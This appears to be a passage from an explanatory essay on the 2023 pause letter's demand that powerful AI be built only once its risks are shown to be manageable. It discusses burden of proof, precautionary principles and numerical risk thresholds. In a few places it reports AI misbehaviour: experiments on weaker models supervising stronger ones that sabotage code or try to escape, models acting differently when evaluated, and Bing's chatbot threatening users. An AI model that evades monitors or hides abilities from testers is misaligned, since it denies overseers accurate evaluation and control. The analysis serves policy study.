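# The 2023 pause letter's demand that powerful AI be built only once its risks are shown to be manageable

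## The 2023 letter and the idea of precaution

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from new technology, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4 was then the newest language model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The institute also made a more general demand, with no end date, that nobody develop powerful AI without well-founded confidence that its effects will be good and its risks manageable.

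The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, but the press took it up a week later. On 29 March, Kahn (2023) described the letter and the first reactions to it in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that before the institute was ready to publish, the embargoed text reached social media and some people maliciously added false names. The number of signatures rose to 27,565 by early May and stands at 31,810.

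The institute's staff wrote the letter. They consulted Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, and the heads of several non-profits that work on AI. The other signatories first saw the letter when the institute asked them to sign, and the institute conceded that not all of them agreed with everything in it. The signatures therefore show wide support for the letter as a whole, but are weaker evidence that each signatory agreed with any particular sentence.

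Besides Bengio and Russell, the Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories includes the neural network pioneer John Hopfield, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Two heads of AI companies signed, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, as did three research scientists at Google's DeepMind laboratory. Nobody who ran OpenAI, Google or Anthropic is on the list.

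The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories did not agree to it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The pause did not cover AI research in general or products already on the market. Kahn noticed that the letter does not define a system's "power". The institute answered two days later that the total computation used in training is a good proxy, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. Laboratories and outside experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, policymakers were to set up regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, an auditing system and liability for harm.

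### The two sentences

The institute began by complaining that AI laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. It then asked four questions. The first three were about machine-made propaganda, the automation of all jobs and the creation of minds that might replace people, and the last was "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The institute wrote that unelected technology executives must not make these decisions. In this debate, loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes.

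The letter then states its standard in two sentences. The first is "Powerful AI systems should be developed only once we are confident that their effects ..." The second adds that this confidence "must be well justified" and must "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects."

The institute next quoted OpenAI's statement that independent review and limits on growth would be needed at some point. It replied, "We agree. That point is now", and introduced its call for a pause with "therefore". The inference needs another premise, found in the letter's opening complaint, that in early 2023 nobody had well-justified confidence about the next generation of models because nobody could reliably control the current one. With that premise, the standard does imply a halt.

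The standard does not imply a six-month halt, though. It implies a pause that lasts until there is confidence that the risks are manageable, and the institute expected the necessary work to take longer than six months. Someone could also support one proposal without the other. They could think the pause unenforceable but still want developers to meet the standard, or accept the standard but believe that a modest successor to GPT-4 would meet it.

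Much of this was older than the letter. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists 23 principles that the institute coordinated at a conference that year. The letter's first paragraph repeats Principle 20, that advanced AI might profoundly change the history of life on Earth and that people should plan for it "with commensurate care and resources". Principle 21 is even closer to the standard's second sentence, since it calls for planning and mitigation of AI risks, especially catastrophic ones, "commensurate with their expected impact".

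Both principles call for effort in proportion to the stakes, and neither requires anyone to stop. A developer that spent heavily on safety research and still had no idea whether its system was safe could claim to have met Principle 21, but could not go ahead under the letter's standard. Principle 6 did call for systems to be safe, "verifiably so where applicable and feasible", but it did not specify what a developer should do where verification is not feasible, whereas the letter would require the developer to wait.

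The other source is OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023. OpenAI describes AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". The institute picked out a hedged sentence: "At some point, it may be important to get independent review" before training future systems. For the nearer term, OpenAI favoured independent audits before release and public standards for when a developer should abandon a training run.

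The rest of the statement differs from the letter. OpenAI wanted to release a series of steadily stronger systems and learn from how people used them, in "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". It argued that planning in a vacuum was very difficult because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far. On this view, much of the evidence about safety comes from building and releasing systems, whereas the letter's standard requires developers to be confident that the risks are manageable before they build them. The two sides disagreed less about the size of the danger, since OpenAI also promised to operate "as if these risks are existential".

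### Burden of proof and standard of proof

Two legal terms apply to demands like this one. The burden of proof is the duty to supply convincing evidence, and the side that bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be.

Suppose a landlord keeps a tenant's deposit because of a stain on the carpet, and nobody took photographs on the day the tenant moved in. With no evidence of when the stain appeared, whoever has the burden of proof loses. The tenant gets the money back if the landlord has to prove that the tenant made the stain, but the landlord keeps it if the tenant has to prove that the stain was already there. The law dictionary quoted in New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* extends the rule to questions whose answer is "simply too difficult to find", a description that fits many questions in AI safety.

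If the tenant does find an old, blurry photograph, the dispute is then about the standard of proof. ICLR's *Burden and standard of proof*, a guide for users of English case law, says that a claimant in a civil case must usually prove it "on a balance of probabilities", which lawyers informally call the 51% test, while a criminal prosecutor must usually make the jury sure of guilt, informally the 99% test. This difference can change the outcome. LSU Law's *Standard of Proof* gives the example of O.J. Simpson, who was acquitted of murder by one jury and found liable by another in a civil suit over the same killings.

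The first sentence of the letter's demand is mostly about the burden of proof. "Only once we are confident" means that if the evidence is evenly balanced, the system should not be built. The second sentence is about the standard of proof. Courts use a few fixed standards, but the institute asked for one that rises with the stakes, so evidence good enough for one model might not be good enough for a more powerful one.

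### Three versions of precaution

Environmental policymakers had a similar argument decades earlier, over the precautionary principle. The principle is a family of rules based on the idea that a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse inaction against serious harm. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2015), found no universally accepted definition, and three texts show how much the versions differ.

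The weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment. The principle doesn't require anyone to prove that a factory or a chemical is safe, it applies only to grave threats, and a government can still reject a measure because it costs too much.

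A group of 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists wanted a stronger principle. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened them in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and its *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) records what they agreed. They complained that ordinary risk assessment gives new products the benefit of the doubt and leaves the victims to prove the damage afterwards. So they lowered the trigger for precaution to any "threats of harm", dropped the reference to cost, and put the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". Read literally, this classic strong version of the principle stops an activity until its backers have shown it to be safe.

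Strong versions of the precautionary principle have drawn heavy criticism. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the principle is incoherent because blocking a product can also do harm, by denying people its benefits, and the principle gives no reason to fear one kind of harm more than the other.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) tries to make the idea workable for regulators. They should begin with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible. Before adopting a measure, they must examine the benefits and drawbacks of acting and of not acting. The measure must be proportionate to their chosen level of protection and open to revision as the science develops. Regulators must not aim at zero risk, "something which rarely exists", though a total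 ban may sometimes be the only possible response. The Commission calls the question of how much risk a society should accept "eminently political".

When the Commission addressed the burden of proof, European law already required advance approval for drugs, pesticides and food additives. It treated such substances as "hazardous until proven otherwise", which left manufacturers to do the scientific work. For everything else, the Commission allowed the burden to shift to the producer case by case, but never as a general rule. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's own summary, states that in most cases consumers and their associations have to demonstrate the danger.

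The letter's standard goes beyond Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which a government could honour by paying for safety research while every laboratory carried on training. It resembles the European Commission's approach to precaution in two ways. It allows risks that are manageable, rather than requiring zero risk, and the confidence it requires rises with the stakes, which is a kind of proportionality.

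On the most important point, however, Wingspread is the closest of the three to the letter's standard, because under both an activity does not go ahead when the evidence is inconclusive. The standard's two sentences also leave out what would be lost by waiting, which the Commission would have insisted on weighing. Elsewhere in the letter, the institute argued that little would be lost, promising a long "AI summer" in which society would enjoy the systems it already had, but that argument is not part of the standard.

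The letter's standard seems best read as a strong precautionary principle for a single class of product, much like the European rule for new drugs. The one difference is that a drug company may make and test its compound before asking for approval, and even the Commission's strict rule leaves room for use "for test purposes". The institute wrote "developed", so its standard applies before the system exists, when only smaller and older models can be tested.

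### The pause that did not happen

The critics Kahn quoted in the first days said little about the two sentences. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs the company Landing AI, called the moratorium "a terrible idea" and thought only governments could enforce it. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objected that the letter added to the hype about AI and drew attention away from harms already happening. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to a pause (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development*).

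By September the institute had shifted its emphasis to legislation, as the title of the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) indicates. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, considered the letter a success because it had made fear of AI respectable, and he now put safety standards ahead of a pause. In remarks quoted in The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous AI pause letter*, he said that stronger models should wait until they met agreed safety standards, and that "agreeing on what the safety standards are will naturally cause the pause".

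No such agreement was reached, and no pause took place. Albergotti (2023) observed in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* that companies and consumers had adopted AI even faster since March. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) described work on advanced systems as "still charging ahead".

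## What has to be shown, and with how much confidence

Tegmark expected that agreement on safety standards would by itself bring about a pause. The letter offers little basis for such an agreement, because it sets no numerical limit on risk and most of its important words have more than one reasonable meaning.

### The wording, phrase by phrase

The standard applies only to "powerful" AI. The institute suggested using training computation as a proxy for power, and policymakers took up the idea. According to Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, both the Biden administration's 2023 executive order and the EU's AI Act used computation to select models for closer oversight. Training computation roughly identifies which systems the standard covers, but it doesn't show whether a given system is safe.

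The letter's word "developed" puts the decision before training. Some of the letter's supporters have since asked for less. Häggström (2025), a mathematical statistician who signed the letter, writes in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that developers should have to demonstrate "prior to deployment" that the risk is small. A check at deployment would come too late if a system did harm while its makers were still training or testing it.

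The most unusual phrase in the demand is "effects will be positive". Aviation authorities limit how often an aircraft may fail, but they don't ask whether more flying would be good for the world. Drug regulators want evidence of benefit, but for a particular illness. The maker of a general-purpose model would have to predict what millions of people will do with it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that some companies' safety frameworks refer to benefits, though only in a limited way. It also warns that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high or harms can't be priced.

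The letter's condition that the effects of powerful AI "will be positive" presumably means positive on balance, since almost any technology has some bad effects. The letter joins this condition to the one about manageable risks with "and", so a developer who could promise a cure for cancer would still have to show that the risks were manageable.

"Risks will be manageable" allows some risk. Safety engineers distinguish inherent risk, which exists before anyone adds safeguards, from residual risk, which remains afterwards. "Manageable" seems to mean that the residual risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues report that AI companies increasingly look instead at marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to a baseline such as a competitor's model or the company's own previous one. If every company does this, each increase can look small while the total risk keeps growing. The letter's standard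 is stricter because it covers all of a system's risks.

"Well justified" rules out confidence based on a feeling. Tegmark made the same point in the Guardian article *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025): "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'." The letter does not specify what kind of justification would be enough.

### Three different bars

Besides confidence, the Future of Life Institute wanted protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In a footnote, it claimed "ample legal precedent" for this. Its example is the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The principles require that AI systems do not "pose unreasonable safety risk".

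The OECD wording in the footnote is a poor match for the phrase it is meant to support. "Beyond a reasonable doubt" describes how sure someone must be, while "unreasonable risk" describes how much danger is allowed. Someone can be certain that motorcycles are dangerous and still think the danger is reasonable. The OECD's wording leaves room to trade risk against benefit and does not specify how strong the evidence must be.

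Suppose a laboratory's engineers think their next model has a 5% chance of doing serious damage. In everyday speech, they are confident that it won't. But they would not have proved this beyond a reasonable doubt, if that means the 99% certainty that lawyers informally attach to criminal trials. Whether the risk is unreasonable depends on the damage. A 5% chance might be tolerable for a day of lost office work but not for a pandemic.

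For the worst outcomes, even 99% confidence that they won't happen is far too low, because a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average.

Physicists met this problem when the Brookhaven laboratory in New York was about to open a new particle collider. The fear was that collisions might create a form of "strange matter" that would go on to consume the Earth. One group of physicists declared the experiments safe "beyond reasonable doubt", having calculated from astronomical evidence that the probability of disaster over ten years was below 1 in 50 million. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied that by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 deaths. If the collider had been certain to kill 120 people, he argued, no government would have allowed it to run, so the bound by itself was not reassuring enough.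 (He did not dispute that there were also good theoretical reasons to expect no disaster at all.)

Any fixed level of confidence will be too strict for small harms or too lax for enormous ones. The standard's second sentence avoids this by requiring more confidence as a system's potential effects grow, and it is the better guide to what the institute was asking for.

### The sliding scale as a formula

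The simplest way to make the scale exact is to hold the expected harm constant:

p = k / L

The highest tolerable probability of a harm, p, is k/L, where L is the size of the possible harm and k is the expected harm that society is willing to accept. Suppose a regulator accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of an accident that kills 1,000 people. Then k is 0.1 deaths a year, and with the same k, the tolerable probability of an event that kills 8 billion people is 0.1 divided by 8 billion, or 1 in 80 billion a year.

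The answer depends heavily on the choice of k. Kent took his from British guidelines on radioactive waste, which he read as ruling out anything with more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people. That makes k five millionths of a death a year, 20,000 times less than in the example above, and lowers the limit for a global catastrophe to about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> a year. He also tried counting the people who would never be born. If ten billion people are alive at any time over the next billion years, and each lives a hundred years, that adds up to 10<sup>17</sup> lives, and the limit falls to 1 in 10<sup>22</sup> a year. He admitted that counting them was controversial.

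Scaling in a straight line would require a harm a thousand times larger to be a thousand times less likely. Kent thought this was, if anything, too permissive. Losing a thousand people is at least a thousand times as bad as losing one. People are also generally averse to risk, which is why they buy insurance. And human extinction would destroy things that a count of deaths leaves out, such as nearly all record of human culture.

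Alvaro de Rujula, who led a safety panel at the European physics laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the collider bound by the world's population. Häggström does a similar multiplication for AI and calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of a new model killing everyone is equivalent to 8,000 deaths, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But he declines to prohibit such a risk on this basis alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by huge losses can support almost any conclusion. Crossing a street has some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, so if the calculation included enough future lives, it would imply that nobody should ever cross one.

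The formula also leaves out benefits. A society might accept a much larger k for its electricity supply than for a fireworks factory. Kent conceded part of this, but pointed out that benefits can justify taking a risk without showing that it is negligible.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a strong form of the argument from benefits. He would go ahead with AI as long as the probability of extinction was below 2%, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. By the formula, a 2% risk means 160 million expected deaths. In discussing the proposal, Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model. If each release carried a 2% risk and the risks were independent, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

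Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, turn the same point into a half-life. If each new generation of AI brings a probability p of permanently losing control, and a new generation arrives every τ years, the chance of still being in control falls to one half after

t = τ × log(1/2) / log(1 − p)

If each new model independently carries a 2% chance of catastrophe, and a new model is built every two months, the chance of at least one catastrophe passes 50% in less than six years. A limit on risk therefore needs to cover a stated period or number of attempts, and the letter includes neither.

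Linear scaling seems a fair starting point. Anyone who wants a laxer rule for extinction than for factory accidents needs an argument about benefits, like Aaronson's. The exact figure matters less among the strictest thresholds, because probably no evidence could establish a probability as low as 1 in 80 billion, let alone 1 in 10<sup>22</sup>.

### Limits in other industries

Engineers have worked with numerical limits for decades. Engels and colleagues cite the American limit for nuclear reactors, and Ziosi and colleagues give the British nuclear limits and the American aviation limit. The last two rows of the table are proposed limits on the risk of extinction. Kent proposed one, and Stuart Russell, who helped with the 2023 letter, proposed the other in the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025).

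| Event | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|
| Damage to a reactor core (US) | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Death caused by a nuclear plant (UK) | "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 a year per plant, "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million |
| Aircraft failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing (US) | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| Human extinction (Russell) | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion a year |
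| Global catastrophe that kills everyone (Kent) | far below 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> a year |

The rows are not directly comparable. Some limits are per year and one is per flight-hour. Damage to a reactor core might not kill anyone, while an aircraft that can't land safely may kill everyone on board. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) distinguishes individual risk, one person's yearly chance of dying, from societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people. A limit on individual risk can't simply carry over to extinction, because a yearly risk of one in a million is small for any one person, but extinction would kill everyone in the same year.

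Russell argued that if the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be lower, and he set it 10 to 100 times lower. This is generous if acceptable risk should fall in proportion to deaths, because extinction would kill 8 million times as many people as a meltdown that killed 1,000. But his starting point is a thousand times stricter than the American limit for core damage. His proposal is best taken as a rough upper limit that people with very different views on how acceptable risk should change with the number of deaths could accept.

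### The calculation about igniting the atmosphere

In one famous case, scientists estimated the odds of extinction before an experiment. During the Second World War, physicists on the American atomic bomb project worried that an explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, and that the energy released might sustain the reaction until the whole atmosphere had burned. Three of them calculated that the hot air would always lose more energy as radiation than the reactions would release. *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* (Yiu, 2020) explains that even at 11 billion degrees, far hotter than any bomb, fusion would supply only a thousandth of the energy lost.

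The 1946 report on this work nevertheless ends by calling for more research, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Häggström finds this "less than reassuring", since the first test had taken place in July 1945. He sees a parallel in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources, and then called for further research, although OpenAI released the model anyway.

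The physicists' report contains no probability of disaster. The well-known figure comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who attributed it to Arthur Compton, the head of one of the project's laboratories. In a passage Yiu reprints, Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and that calculation put it at "slightly less".

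Later writers have misquoted the number. The Guardian and Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* both give "one in three million", while Engels and colleagues give three in 100,000, which is 90 times higher.

Probably no one ever calculated the three-in-a-million figure. Hans Bethe, who ran the project's theoretical division, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". In 1976 Bethe had written, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." The article is better evidence of what risk Compton thought acceptable than of what the risk was. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is equivalent to roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

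### The Compton constant

Despite this history, Tegmark has presented Compton as a model for AI companies. In May 2025 he urged them to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks). The Guardian reported that he hoped a figure agreed by several companies would create the "political will" for global safety rules. It also reported that he had calculated a 90% probability that highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

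Tegmark and three of his students wrote the paper that introduced the term, and it is more modest. Engels and colleagues had weaker AI models try to supervise stronger ones in four games: identifying a liar, judging a debate, finding sabotage hidden in code and stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis. From the results, they estimated how often supervision would succeed against a model 400 points stronger on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. The estimates were 51.7% for the debate, where guessing would succeed half the time, 13.5% for the liar, 10% for the sabotage and 9.4% for the escape.

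These failure rates of roughly 50 to 90% come from games. The strong models misbehaved because they were instructed to, and the researchers caution that playing at escape is very different from escaping. They leave more realistic tests to future work and hope those will yield an estimate of the Compton constant. Unlike Compton's figure, such an estimate would at least be based on an experiment that others can repeat and criticise.

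### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

For now, the available numbers are personal judgements. The interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* quotes three estimates of the chance that AI will cause catastrophic harm to humanity: 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, 20% from Elon Musk and 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google. Engels and colleagues contrast the views of two pioneers of neural networks. Geoffrey Hinton considers loss of control the default outcome, while Yann LeCun thinks its probability is negligible. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the lawyers Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) conclude that there is no scientific consensus on the probability of human extinction. They also cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers believed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out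 nuclear war.

These estimates are very rough because they rest on no record of past cases and no accepted model. Most have no time limit, and they do not all concern the same event. The scenarios in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) include criminals using AI to make biological weapons, a rogue system attacking infrastructure, and an AI that improves itself faster than people can follow. Someone who counts all of these will name a higher figure than someone who counts only loss of control. Amodei's estimate in 2023 was 10 to 20%.

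Russell has concluded that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". Given his limits, that implies an actual risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is equivalent to Pichai's 10% spread over a century.

Only an enormous error in the estimates would change that conclusion. Even if Pichai's figure, the lowest of the three from business leaders, were a thousand times too high, the remaining risk spread over a century would be one in a million a year, still 100 times the looser end of Russell's range.

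A sceptic like LeCun can reply that all these numbers are like Compton's three in a million, a figure made up for something that cannot happen. That may be right, but Bethe had a calculation from well-established physics that showed why the atmosphere would not ignite, and nobody has an equivalent theory of why advanced AI would stay under control.

The letter's standard requires the developer to show that the risk is manageable. Kent distinguishes an estimate of a risk from a bound, a level that the evidence shows the risk to be below. He argues that people who have only a bound to go on should ask whether they would still go ahead if the risk were exactly that high. A developer that can show only that the risk of extinction from a new model is below 5% has not met the letter's standard, even if the true risk is zero.

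### Proposed risk thresholds for AI

Kent wanted acceptable levels of risk to be debated and settled well before any dangerous experiment, with the debate including experts who had no stake in the experiment. Governments and companies took up a version of this idea for AI at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable", and 27 countries and the EU said they would work out thresholds in time for the next summit, in France. A risk threshold here is a level of risk, stated in advance, above which a developer may not build or release a system.

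Researchers disagreed about how much thresholds should rely on estimates of risk. Koessler and colleagues argued in 2024 that thresholds should refer mainly to risk itself, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm, as they do in aviation. Raman and colleagues at Berkeley were less sure that this would work on its own, because estimates for rare and unprecedented disasters depend on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range instead of a clear cutoff. They still wanted developers to quantify likelihood and impact where possible, but also to use qualitative judgement and set thresholds with a margin for error. They argued for setting "good, not perfect" thresholds now. They also wanted thresholds to cover harms beyond weapons and cyberattacks, such as mass discrimination, which no test of a model's abilities would reveal.

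In practice, companies mostly chose capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. One such ability is helping to make a biological weapon. Ziosi and colleagues object that an ability shows only that a harm is possible, while its likelihood also depends on who wants to cause it and what stands in their way. Without that information, it is hard to justify calling any particular safeguard sufficient. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* is harsher, arguing that AI safety frameworks fail to address the old question "How safe is safe enough?". The paper revisits work on that question by the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who held that the risk people will accept cannot be separated from how they perceive it. If he was right, engineers cannot work out k by themselves, and some researchers cited by Ziosi and colleagues accordingly want the public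 to have a say in setting thresholds.

As of September 2026 there was still no agreed figure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the existing thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. Its example is "meaningful uplift", a common phrase for the help a model might give to someone making a biological weapon. The phrase identifies a real danger but includes no number, so two companies could test the same model and disagree about whether it had reached the threshold.

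## Who has to prove it, and to whom

When two companies test the same model, disagree about whether it is too dangerous, and have little evidence to go on, the side with the burden of proof loses. The letter's standard only partly settles which side that is. It implies that a system should not be built until someone has shown that its risks are manageable, but it doesn't specify who must show this or whom they must convince.

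### A model that passes its tests

Suppose a company has trained a new model and wants to release it. Before any testing, experts estimate a 20% chance that the model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. The company's testers spend a month trying to get such help from the model and fail. Experience with older models suggests that the testers' methods find this kind of ability 70% of the time when it is there and never give a false positive.

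Out of 100 models like this one, 20 would have the ability, and the tests would miss 6 of those. The other 80 would be harmless and pass. So 86 would pass, including 6 dangerous ones, which leaves a 7% chance that this one is dangerous.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in Science in 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warn that tests can sometimes demonstrate dangerous abilities but "cannot reliably rule them out". A model that fails at a task in the laboratory may manage it in a slightly different setting, or after someone improves the model.

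What happens next depends on the rule:

- If the developer must prove safety, and the standard of proof is 99%, then 93% is not enough. The company has to hold the model back.
- If a government must prove danger, it has only a 7% suspicion. It loses even under the much lower standard of the civil courts, and the company can release the model.
- If the likelier view wins, the company can also release the model, which is probably harmless.

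The last two rules give the same result here but different results when the evidence of danger is stronger. In the table, the developer and the government must each meet a 99% threshold.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Developer must prove safety | Likelier view wins | Government must prove danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Release | Release | Release |
| 7% | Hold back | Release | Release |
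| 60% | Hold back | Hold back | Release |
| 99.5% | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back |

If the standard of proof is 99% confidence, the side with the burden of proof loses whenever the probability that the risks are manageable is between 1% and 99%. If the standard were 51%, that range would shrink to between 49% and 51%, and it would hardly matter who had the burden. Under the letter's demand, the required confidence rises with the stakes, so the burden matters most for the most dangerous systems.

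The company could test again. Three rounds of tests, each with its own 70% chance of finding the ability, would bring the risk below 1%. But this works only if the rounds don't all miss the ability for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues point out that advanced systems, like people, might behave differently when someone is evaluating them. An ability that stayed hidden in the first round because of this would probably stay hidden in the next two, and the risk would stay close to 7%.

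### Two kinds of error

Any rule will sometimes hold back a harmless model or release a dangerous one. In the example, requiring developers to prove safety would hold back all 86 models that passed, of which 80 are harmless and 6 are dangerous. Either of the other rules would release all 86. Requiring proof is therefore better if releasing a dangerous model is more than about 13 times as bad as holding back a harmless one.

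More generally, it makes sense to hold a model back when its chance of being dangerous is higher than

p = B / (B + D)

where B is the benefit lost by holding back a harmless model and D is the damage done by releasing a dangerous one. If D is 99 times B, the limit is 1%.

The two errors also harm different people. Holding back a harmless model deprives the developer of revenue and everyone else of the model's benefits. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Thierer, 2022) emphasises that these lost benefits are hard to see. A patient whose drug arrives five years late because researchers lacked a better model will never know it. Releasing a dangerous model mostly hurts people who have never dealt with the company. However many people die, the company's own loss can't go beyond bankruptcy.

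A developer left to decide for itself would receive much of the benefit but bear only a small share of any very large damage, so it has reason to give that damage too little weight.

### The case for making developers prove safety

*Shifting the burden of proof* (Wasil, 2023) responds to an assumption among some people who test language models that a model is safe if independent testers find nothing wrong with it. Wasil wanted companies to supply evidence of safety instead, and a government or government-approved body to review it.

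His first reason is that one error is much worse than the other. Releasing a model could at worst end humanity, while holding it back could at worst delay safe AI by years or decades. This argument is persuasive for a model that could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but much less so for one whose worst likely misuse is more effective spam.

A more widely applicable argument is that developers know how they trained the model and what went wrong along the way, and outsiders often don't. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that the secrecy of AI laboratories makes it difficult or impossible to check their safety claims. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives a small example. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report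 on the cause, so other researchers couldn't learn from it.

Developers also have the money. Wasil expected independent auditors to have smaller budgets, less expertise and poorer access to the newest models than the companies they were checking. Bengio and colleagues doubt that governments can quickly build the expertise needed to test AI reliably. Since developers collect the profits, it seems fair for them to pay for the proof, rather than taxpayers or the people at risk.

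Perhaps the best argument for making developers prove safety is that it gives them a reason to investigate risks. If a government has to prove danger, a company can be better off not looking for it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that an engineer's helpful email about a design flaw may later sway a jury against the company. If the developer has to prove safety, it can't release a system whose risks it doesn't know. But a company that needs reassuring evidence may choose easy tests, so someone else has to judge the evidence.

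Other dangerous industries already work this way. According to *Affirmative safety*, a 2024 paper on AI risk management, manufacturers in fields with mature risk management have to show that they keep risks below an acceptable level. Wasil's model is the FDA, the American drug regulator, which makes companies do the research and win approval at each of several phases before they can sell a drug.

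Bengio and colleagues prefer the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation, medical devices and defence software use safety cases. Under their proposal, governments would set the risk thresholds, employ experts to examine each case and hold developers liable if their claims turned out to be false. It is easier to show that a weak system is safe, so people who expect AI to remain a modest tool should expect a light burden of proof. For this reason, they think the proposal could win support even from people who disagree about how powerful AI will become.

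Wasil conceded that nobody had yet worked out what evidence would be enough, and he did not put the chance of an FDA-style system for AI in the United States above 50%.

### A dissent at the World Court

Lawyers have made a similar argument about states. In 1995 New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen an old case against French nuclear testing in the South Pacific. New Zealand could hardly inspect France's test site itself. The court refused the request, but Judge Christopher Weeramantry dissented. Druzin and colleagues recount that he thought it logical to reverse the burden of proof where an activity might do irreversible damage, because the party causing the danger may hold much of the necessary information.

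Druzin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. They argue that developers should fully understand the threat from their products before selling them, so states should not authorise the products until they do. They find some precedent in environmental law. The UN's World Charter for Nature (1982) states that where the possible harms of activities "are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". Under a 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic, countries that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste at sea had to report studies showing that the dumping would be harmless.

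They acknowledge in their paper that a reversed burden of proof does not yet have enough international support to count as settled law. In a 2010 dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river, the same court held that a precautionary approach does not by itself reverse the burden. Lawyers still disagree about what the precautionary principle requires, and on a weaker reading it only permits governments to restrict an activity. The human rights law on which the paper also relies currently binds states but not private companies.

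A government that wants to put the burden of proof on AI developers can find good legal support for doing so, including a defence if another country complains that the restrictions break trade rules. The argument that international law already requires governments to do this is much weaker.

### The case for making critics prove danger

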